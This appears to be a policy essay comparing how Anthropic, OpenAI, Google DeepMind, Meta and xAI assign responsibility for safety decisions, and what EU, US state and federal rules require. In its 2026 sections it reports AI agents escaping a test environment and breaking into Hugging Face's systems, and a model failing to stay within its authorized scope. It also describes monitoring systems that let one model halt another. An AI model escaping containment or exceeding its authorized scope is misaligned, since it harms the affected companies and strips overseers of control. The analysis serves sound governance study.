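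In July 2026, version 3.4 settled a disputed case. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools made up the loss. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this does not meet the threshold, because such a trend might continue rather than accelerate. The reasoning is plausible, but the revision made the threshold harder to meet just as the company was approaching it. The officer who helps propose such changes also approves decisions that depend on them.

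METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later examined the company's reasoning with access to a private version of the August report and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. McCandlish wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" of METR's work to protect commercial secrets and avoid helping others go faster, and accepted that this made the work harder to check.

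On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic declared the threshold met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, according to an amendment to its stock market prospectus quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

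The determination counts against the most cynical view of the July revision, that Anthropic rewrote the threshold to avoid meeting it. A company with that aim would be unlikely to announce to prospective investors four months later that, based on expected progress, it had met the threshold. The determination does less to resolve METR's concern that the warning may have come late.

The old policy would have required a pause if a model crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. Under version 3.4, the strictest remaining commitment applies if Anthropic has built, or will imminently build, a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. Version 3.4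 leaves judgment calls about how the policy applies to the officer, who would therefore decide whether such a model is imminent and whether the evidence about competitors is clear.

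## Safety decision owners at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final decision on a Risk Report. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the equivalent decision alone, after a staff committee advises him. At Google DeepMind, one or more internal councils decide, and at Meta, a leadership team does. xAI planned to give each major risk an owner but did not specify who approves a release.

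METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies whose policies contain some provision for accountability, including Anthropic and the four companies in the table. The presence of such a provision is therefore little help in identifying who decides. The table describes the framework OpenAI published in April 2025 and the other three companies' documents from February 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may assign the roles differently.

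| Company | Who assesses risk | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Named person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff write reports, and the Safety Advisory Group judges them | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or someone he designates | The board | None |
| Google DeepMind | Staff test models and write a response plan | Not specified | One or more councils | Not specified | None |
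| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | The same teams and reviewers | A leadership team | Not specified | None |
| xAI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | None, but each major risk would have an owner |

### How OpenAI divides a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

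Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Staff test it and write a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee appointed by OpenAI's leadership, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for more research. If it has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause harm, how OpenAI would prevent this, and what risk would remain. The group can then recommend release, stronger safeguards, or a more limited release, or it can ask for more tests.

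OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group sends its recommendation to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or to someone he designates, who decides whether to accept the remaining risk and what resources the safeguards get. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it. Altman sat on that committee until September 2024.

The advisory group has some power over classification. It judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. If the group finds that a model is Critical, OpenAI must protect that model during development. But the group cannot stop a release, because leadership can decide without it. OpenAI says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster.'" The group has responsibility and presumably expertise but, like Ruiz at the warehouse company, lacks authority.

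Members serve one-year terms, and leadership decides whether to reappoint them. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Regular turnover can bring in fresh views, but a member who often recommends delay relies on the leaders whose plans she is delaying to reappoint her. She also probably knows what they would like to hear, which breaks one of Tetlock's conditions for useful accountability.

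OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must also judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has no rule requiring its board to approve this kind of argument, so the ordinary procedure would presumably apply, and the chief executive would decide.

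The framework does not name the group's members. An OpenAI spokesperson said in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the group for two months, but the role of chair is supposed to rotate. A second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company meets its legal duties and has a section on who is responsible for managing risk. It assigns compliance in the United States to one OpenAI company and compliance in the European Union to another, whose board oversees the risks there. The document refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides on a release.

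OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published that November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. It says that OpenAI's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and that the board's committee may oversee them. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every deployment the framework covers. The wording could be looser because the new system involves more decisions, many of them too minor for a committee, but it doesn't specify which ones the group will see.

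### Councils, senior leaders and risk owners

Google DeepMind wrote in its *Frontier Safety Framework* that when a model reaches an alert threshold, appropriate governance bodies review and approve the response plan. Its examples were its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Samadi's *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* outlines a process that runs from early-warning tests through mitigation to "risk acceptance", when someone must decide that the remaining risk is tolerable. A council outside the laboratory may be less attached to a model than the people who built it. But Google DeepMind listed the councils as possibilities and did not give each a defined task, so an outsider could not tell which one to question about a particular release, which is what a British bank's responsibilities map is meant to show.

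At Meta, the research and product teams review the risk that remains after safeguards, and reviewers from other disciplines join them as needed. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more tests, or requires more safeguards. The leadership team has enough authority to carry out its decision, but its members are probably also responsible for the product's success, and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* describes no separate body that could object. The chief executive could presumably overrule them, but appealing to him would add little independence.

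xAI's draft *Risk Management Framework* comes closest to assigning responsibility for a result. The company wrote that it intended to designate risk owners to reduce the risks it had identified, with separate owners for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and loss of control, for example. This would tell colleagues whom to ask about a particular danger. However, an owner who has to reduce a risk does not necessarily have the power to stop a release that increases it. The draft gave the owners no such power and said nothing about their seniority or whom they would report to. A risk owner at xAI who also had to improve Grok would face the same conflict of duties as Carlos Abarca at TSB.

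Dividing ownership by type of danger can also leave gaps. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers without being told to, the incident would involve both cybersecurity and loss of control, so each owner could reasonably expect the other to deal with it. Someone would also have to look for dangers that fit neither category.

### OpenAI's head of preparedness

OpenAI's head of preparedness has been a better-known safety post than any of these. Capacity's *Sam Altman creates OpenAI's 'head of preparedness' role to tackle AI risks* (2026) reports that the head of preparedness leads the technical strategy and execution of the *Preparedness Framework*. Capacity calls the role new, but OpenAI created it in 2023. The framework's appendix on decision-making does not mention the role.

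OpenAI has changed its head of preparedness often. It moved the first, Aleksander Madry, to a job on AI reasoning within a year, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng then led the work, but Weng left the company a few months later and Quiñonero Candela moved to recruiting in 2025. Altman advertised the post on December 27, 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused 'Head of Preparedness'*. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, according to Noqta's *OpenAI Hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness* (2026).

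Scandinaro held the post for about half a year, then stayed at the company to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeats a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said it still had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior staff now own separate risks. The previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had left in July.

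The Next Web makes a fair case for splitting up the work. A central team may write warnings that nobody acts on, whereas specialists inside the engineering teams can influence a system while colleagues are building it. But those specialists work for teams with products to ship, and possibly no one below the head of safety sees how the risks combine. OpenAI's reply partly answers this objection, because all three leaders report to one identifiable person, Jain. However, a head of safety has other duties, unlike the specialist Weber recommended.

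OpenAI's head of preparedness post has lasted longer than any of its holders, at least on paper. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists the head of preparedness and the head of safety systems among those who may propose changes to it. Within three months, OpenAI had moved one of the two to other work, and the other, Heidecke, had left. Someone who asked OpenAI only whether it had a head of preparedness, as Kalev and colleagues asked employers about diversity staff, could easily miss both the vacancy and the rapid turnover. Turnover matters because each new head has to learn which tests are reliable and which colleagues will cooperate.

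### Who decided what in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not running its monitoring system on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

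OpenAI has not identified anyone who decided against monitoring the test, and perhaps nobody made that decision. Its framework requires safeguards for a High model before release, and only a Critical model also needs them during development, so the rules may not cover an internal test of a model below Critical. The advisory group could have settled whether the framework covered this test, but someone would have had to ask it. Scandinaro was still head of preparedness, and judging what models can do was central to his team's work. Having someone in that post was therefore not enough to prevent the mistake, although outsiders cannot tell whether anyone consulted his team about the test.

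Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in research clusters for tasks that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work separately before restoring it. The company said it made the decision to secure its research systems, but did not say which person or team made it.

The next decision followed the framework more closely. On August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model it was developing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, bases this conclusion on internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration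 of its plan to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's advisory group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and Altman is responsible for accepting the remaining risk. The announcement of the pause mentions neither the group nor Altman. It lists "OpenAI" as its author and uses "we" throughout, so the public does not know whether the group recommended the pause and Altman agreed, or Altman acted first.

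On August 18, OpenAI said that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) for about two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it used the pause to better isolate its training systems, expand monitoring, and strengthen its alignment training. It also made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which adds about 20 percent to the computing required, according to Constantin. This rule closed the gap that the July breach exposed, and the company can check whether its teams follow the rule.

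Altman comes closest to being a documented decision-maker here. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes his post on X that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment." He explained the decision in public and had the power to make it under the framework. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. This does not show that either company was wrong, because they had different models. But having a dedicated safety officer evidently does not always make a company more likely to pause.

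On September 1, OpenAI announced that it had concluded from further tests that Astra met the Critical threshold. Later that month, a configuration error gave a model in training limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that training resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI again explained its reasons but did not say who had ordered the pause or approved the restart.

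OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version. In September, Reuters carried a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope during internal tests. In November, OpenAI gave the more general explanation that it holds back models, including this one, when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It did not say who made the decision or whether the advisory group or the board's committee had reviewed it.

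The pauses were expensive, and OpenAI made them while preparing to sell shares to the public, so they are good evidence that its leaders will sometimes accept a delay. They are weaker evidence that the advisory group works, because the breach had also brought bad publicity and pressure from lawmakers, which could have persuaded a chief executive to pause without any committee. The timing suggests that a written threshold can be useful even during staff changes. OpenAI had defined Critical cybersecurity ability before it built Astra, and applied that definition within about a week of reportedly breaking up the team that specialized in such assessments.

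California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach on November 16. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the suit names two OpenAI organizations and 100 unidentified defendants whom the state may name later. After TSB's failure, by contrast, regulators could look up which executive had been responsible for the migration.

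### One decision owner or a committee

At OpenAI, a committee advises and one person decides. The case for a single decider is that he cannot blame a vote for the decision, and everyone knows whom to question about it. He can also act quickly, which mattered when OpenAI found in early August that Astra might be more dangerous than expected. But he may be wrong, or want the release too much, and advisers without a veto can only try to persuade him.

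*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the 2023 version, proposes that four groups must all approve a risky release. Mowshowitz would also let any of them halt work in an emergency. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in 1986 after engineers had warned against it. The engineers could advise but had no veto, and the decision-makers were under political pressure.

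Suppose four reviewers can each veto a release, and each overlooks a real danger 30 percent of the time, independently of the others. All four would overlook the same danger about 0.8 percent of the time (0.3⁴). But if each also independently vetoes 10 percent of safe releases, together they would block about 34 percent of them (1 − 0.9⁴). A company would accept that many false alarms only if it thought a dangerous release was far worse than a delay to a safe one. This may be true of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but not of most software updates.

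However, the reviewers are unlikely to be independent of one another, because they read the same reports and may work for the same executive. If the testers underestimate a model, as OpenAI did before the July breach, all four reviewers could miss the danger. A fifth reviewer would then help less than giving one of the four the staff to run separate tests.

In the 2006 study, women made larger gains after employers set up diversity committees than after they appointed full-time diversity staff. This supports involving several departments, but it does not show who should approve an AI model. The committees worked over many years, and slow decisions did little harm, so they are a better example for OpenAI's advisory group than for the person who decides on a release.

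Stopping a model and releasing one may also need different arrangements. According to The Insider, OpenAI now has a system called Control Room that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A second AI model monitors the one in training and can give that order without human approval. If the control system fails, OpenAI's frontier research models stop working until it recovers. A false alarm wastes some computing time, so it makes sense to let many people, and even software, stop a run. Restarting it is riskier, so that decision should belong to a named person who has read the evidence.

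OpenAI could keep its single decider and still make the committee's advice harder to ignore. It could require the chief executive to tell the board in writing, before a release, why he rejected any of the committee's recommendations. The board, rather than the chief executive, could appoint the committee's chair. Neither change would let the committee block a release, but the board would learn about a disagreement while it could still act on it.

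### Outside assessments

Independent raters have generally placed OpenAI behind Anthropic and ahead of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The July 2025 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI a D each. SaferAI, another nonprofit, rated the companies' risk management the same month and gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. Google DeepMind ranks above Meta in the first list and below it in the second, so the order partly depends on what the raters measured.

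Both ratings cover much more than who makes decisions, and both rely heavily on what companies publish. A company can therefore raise its score by describing a committee in more detail, even if no one listens to it. Meyer and Rowan would expect companies to do this. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* examined the 2025 framework more closely and judged it clearer than its predecessor but underspecified. The framework generally does not say how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, so the article concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment." This vagueness also gives the advisory group little to cite when it disagrees with the chief executive.

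Evaluators who work inside a company could learn more. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four groups will examine how OpenAI's models behave, how the company trains and monitors them, and whether its tests miss anything. Their assignments do not include reviewing the advisory group's recommendations or how often Altman follows them.

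The terms would also make that difficult to report. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's conditions. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can check a claim about a model by testing the model, but it would probably have to rely on employees to learn who objected to a release and who overruled them. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators, but he argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

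## Laws and public commitments that require assigned safety roles

OpenAI and Anthropic created their safety roles themselves and can change or abolish them. A law could make such a role harder to abolish. Depending on its wording, it might require only that the role exist, or it might also require the company to name the person who holds it, give that person certain powers, or have an outsider check the work. Britain's Senior Managers Regime does much of this for banks. The main European and American texts on frontier AI require less.

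### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in May 2024 (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). Others had joined by February 2025 (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The companies promised to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" for carrying out their other commitments, such as keeping risks below thresholds they set in advance (ETO AGORA's copy of the commitments, 2024). They also promised to keep reviewing their internal arrangements for accountability.

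A company could keep this promise by adding a line to a product manager's job description. The commitment does not specify how senior the person must be or what they can decide, and each company decides what resources are sufficient. METR later found some provision for accountability in 12 companies' safety policies, so the promise was evidently easy to keep on paper.

Four developers had made a more specific promise at the earlier Bletchley Park summit, agreeing to open their systems to testing before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access, according to Computer Weekly. The magazine asked the British government when it would make such commitments mandatory, and a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves."

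### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. These companies can comply by following the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025, or by showing that another approach is adequate. Independent experts led the drafting of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which addresses severe risks. One of the chapter's ten commitments sets out who is responsible for those risks. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, the work is divided as follows.

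| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who also run research or products, and the managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Assessing risks and monitoring how the company manages them | At least one executive who does not run research or products |
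| Assurance | Telling the board whether these efforts are adequate | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

The Code presumes that a company with this arrangement has met its duty to define responsibilities. Other arrangements may be acceptable, and smaller companies can use simpler ones.

Under the arrangement, a separate executive, closer to Weber's specialist, can monitor executives who manage both a timetable and a risk, as Carlos Abarca did at TSB. Both of Anthropic's known Responsible Scaling Officers had senior technical jobs, so neither would have fitted the description of the monitoring executive. Anthropic could assign that role to someone else or show that it complies in another way.

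Companies that sign the Code must also give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because testing a large model can take a lot of it, and a safety team that has to borrow it from the researchers may get it only after the model is finished. Under the Code, companies should also have a healthy "risk culture". One suggested sign is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns.

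The commitment on responsibility does not give the monitoring executive a veto. A company must determine whether a model's risks are acceptable before putting the model on the market, but the commitment does not specify who decides. The American affirmative action rules that Kalev and colleagues quoted were stricter on this point, because they required the responsible official to have authority as well as resources.

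The Code's rules on record-keeping may be as useful as its list of roles. Companies must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and give this information to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, on request. They must also give the office their reports on each model, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. When OpenAI paused its training in 2026, it did not tell the public who had made the decision, but the AI Office could ask for that information.

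The Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can request information, demand access to a model, or recall one. This work requires skilled people, and in 2025 the experts who led the drafting wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also complained that it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier of AI development." Like the warehouse company, the regulator thus had a goal that nobody was responsible for meeting. The office may have assigned someone that job since then.

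### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies mainly to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten matters. These include "instituting internal governance practices" to ensure that it carries out the others, and reviewing risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

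These duties let the developer choose its practices, and it could rely on a safety officer, a committee, or neither. However, the duty to comply makes that choice binding. If a developer writes that its safety officer must approve every release, it breaks the law by releasing a model without that approval. The state would find it very hard to prove a violation if the developer had written only that senior leaders take safety into account.

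Developers therefore have a reason to promise less in the document that the state can enforce. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for the California law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz reproduces, called it weaker than the policy and objected that it has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, because Anthropic once finished its tests three days late, and a company that could be fined for such a delay would set itself looser deadlines. But the duties of Anthropic's officer come from the voluntary policy, so if only the compliance framework counts under the law, California may be unable to enforce them.

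Mowshowitz, who supports mandatory risk assessments, is harsher in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He describes the two documents as one submission for the law and another "for real", and suspects that a determined company could game any required report without much difficulty.

A developer can change its framework, but must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. It cannot quietly stop consulting a safety officer while keeping her role in the framework. Employees may be better placed than regulators to notice if she is no longer consulted. The law requires large developers to have an anonymous channel for reporting violations, and protects employees who tell the attorney general about a violation they have reasonable cause to believe occurred.

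An early version of New York's RAISE Act went further and would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. This would not have given those people any particular powers, but it would have made it harder for everyone at the company to assume that someone else was in charge. New York later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law. If the amended act requires only a description of internal governance, developers can again decide whether anyone holds such a post.

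Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits. An auditor can discover that a safety post is vacant or that colleagues ignore the person in it, but only if the audit covers how the company makes decisions as well as how its models behave.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the main terms quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into other systems. Each will also "empower an internal team" to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator will check the same things. Both will report to an independent committee of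 the board.

This gives the board committee a source of information other than the chief executive, as a bank's board has when the chief risk officer reports to it directly. The word "empower" is promising but vague. The team is supposed to make sure the company fixes problems, which it can do only if it can give orders to engineers or get help from someone who can.

The outside check is also loosely defined. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies have no common auditor or testing method and will meet regularly to agree on standards. A company can therefore choose its own auditor and help write the standard that the auditor applies. The signatories acknowledged that governments might later make these steps law.

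Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a significant positive step." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Both descriptions may be right. Meta's 2025 framework did not describe a separate body that could object to a release, so an internal team that can report directly to the board would be an improvement if Meta gives it any power.

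### Federal proposals

Anthropic confirmed in October 2026 that it had given members of Congress a draft safety bill. The bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer.

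The evaluators would have the most clearly defined job in the bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The risk would have to involve either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. A company that ignored its safety staff would not meet this threshold unless the danger was that severe.

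The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In response to criticism, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, promised to make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

The FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill sponsored by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* in The News International. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, considers it much stronger than Anthropic's bill on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write rules. He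 prefers Anthropic's bill on auditors, who would work on a continuing basis and have better access to information. The power to write rules could matter for safety roles because an agency that had it might be able to require a named officer later without a new law.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation that go further than the October draft. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally, or releasing it. A government agency or approved third party would test models and audit companies, and independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. The authorities could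 block a model's training or release if its safeguards did not match its abilities.

Neither Mynavi News nor Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists a named safety officer or a signed certification among the principles. The press and law firm accounts of Anthropic's October bill also mention neither. American law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, so requiring a similar signature on a risk assessment would not be radical.

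In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. He doesn't think liability alone is enough. If a company were sued for such harm, its shareholders would bear most of the cost, whereas Abarca had to pay his own fine.

Amodei's essay also suggests more concretely what "sufficient resources" might mean. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving over 100 more. It had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The company can reverse these decisions, but outsiders can measure staff moves and delays more easily than they can judge whether a team has been "empowered."

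### When the role exists only on paper

Suppose a developer lists a head of safety in its published framework and promises there that she will review every major release. Her colleagues then stop showing her test results, and the company releases its next model without telling her. The table shows what each law or public commitment requires and what could happen to the company.

| Text | Role required | Person named | Powers required | Outside check | Possible consequence |
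|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Yes, but unspecified | No | Resources only | None on roles | Criticism |
| EU Code | Four responsibilities | No, only positions | Resources and information, but no veto | AI Office, and auditors where appropriate | Information requests, a recall, or a fine under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the developer's framework creates one | No | Only those in the framework | Attorney general | Fines for breaking the framework or misleading the public |
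| White House Accord | An internal team and a board committee | No | An "empowered" team, undefined | An auditor the company chooses | Criticism |
| Anthropic's draft bill | None reported | None reported | None reported | Registered evaluators | A judge can suspend a model if the danger is extreme and imminent |
| Amodei's principles | None reported | None reported | None reported | Approved auditors and embedded evaluators | The authorities can block training or release |

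California has the simplest case against this company because the company broke a promise in its own framework. CIO Dive reports fines of up to $1 million per violation. One such fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to be required to publish a framework, so a developer in a hurry might accept it, though a public lawsuit could do the developer more damage.

The fine could be much larger in Europe, where Article 101 of the AI Act allows up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $10 billion could have to pay $300 million. But the Code is voluntary, and a company that departs from it does not automatically break the Act. The Commission would probably have to show that the company's risk assessment or safeguards were inadequate, not just that the company had ignored its head of safety.

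The Seoul commitments and the White House Accord carry no penalties of their own, but California prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer that falsely claimed to have the accord's internal team could therefore be breaking state law, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

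In all these cases, the company would pay any fine, and the executive who decided not to consult the head of safety would pay nothing unless the company punished him. Under a regime like Britain's, a regulator could ask whether he had taken reasonable steps. It could also ask the head of safety why she had not noticed that the test results had stopped coming, but that would be fair only if she had the power to demand the results.

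## Whether the finding carries over to AI safety

The argument from the 2006 diversity study to AI safety has four steps:

1. In the workplaces that Kalev and colleagues studied, assigning responsibility for diversity preceded broader gains than training managers did.
2. Assigning responsibility worked because it prevented decoupling between policy and practice.
3. AI developers' safety frameworks are open to the same gap.
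4. Developers should therefore name someone responsible for carrying out their frameworks.

The claim about diversity programs has the best support, although a change of leadership could explain part of the difference. The claim is also about averages, and putting someone in charge doesn't always help. Universities that hired chief diversity officers, for example, saw no clear change in faculty hiring.

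The claim about decoupling is an inference, because Kalev and colleagues did not check whether managers followed their employer's programs, for example by advertising every job. Dobbin and colleagues later found that several rules worked better where a diversity manager or a federal agency was watching, which fits this explanation. But a diversity manager who sets up new recruiting trips is adding an activity rather than closing a gap between policy and practice. Similarly, a safety officer who makes sure that staff run the required tests would help only if staff would otherwise skip some of them, while one who invents better tests could help even if staff already follow the rules.

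Some evidence suggests that AI developers fall short of their promises. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on showing where content came from, for example with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Meyer and Rowan might have predicted this, since outsiders can look for a watermark but cannot inspect a company's internal security. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their safety frameworks. Anthropic's eleven-month gap in its classifiers is one documented lapse, but nobody has measured how common such lapses are.

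*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two forms of decoupling, a distinction it takes from the organizational researchers Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell. In policy-practice decoupling, people don't do what the policy requires. In means-ends decoupling, they do it, but it has little effect on the result. Suppose a framework requires a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Staff could skip the test, or they could run it on time and badly underestimate what the model can do. An officer can catch a skipped test by checking a calendar, but catching a bad one takes expertise and probably a second team of testers. Bromley and Powell expect means-ends decoupling where outcomes are hard to measure, as they are in AI safety.

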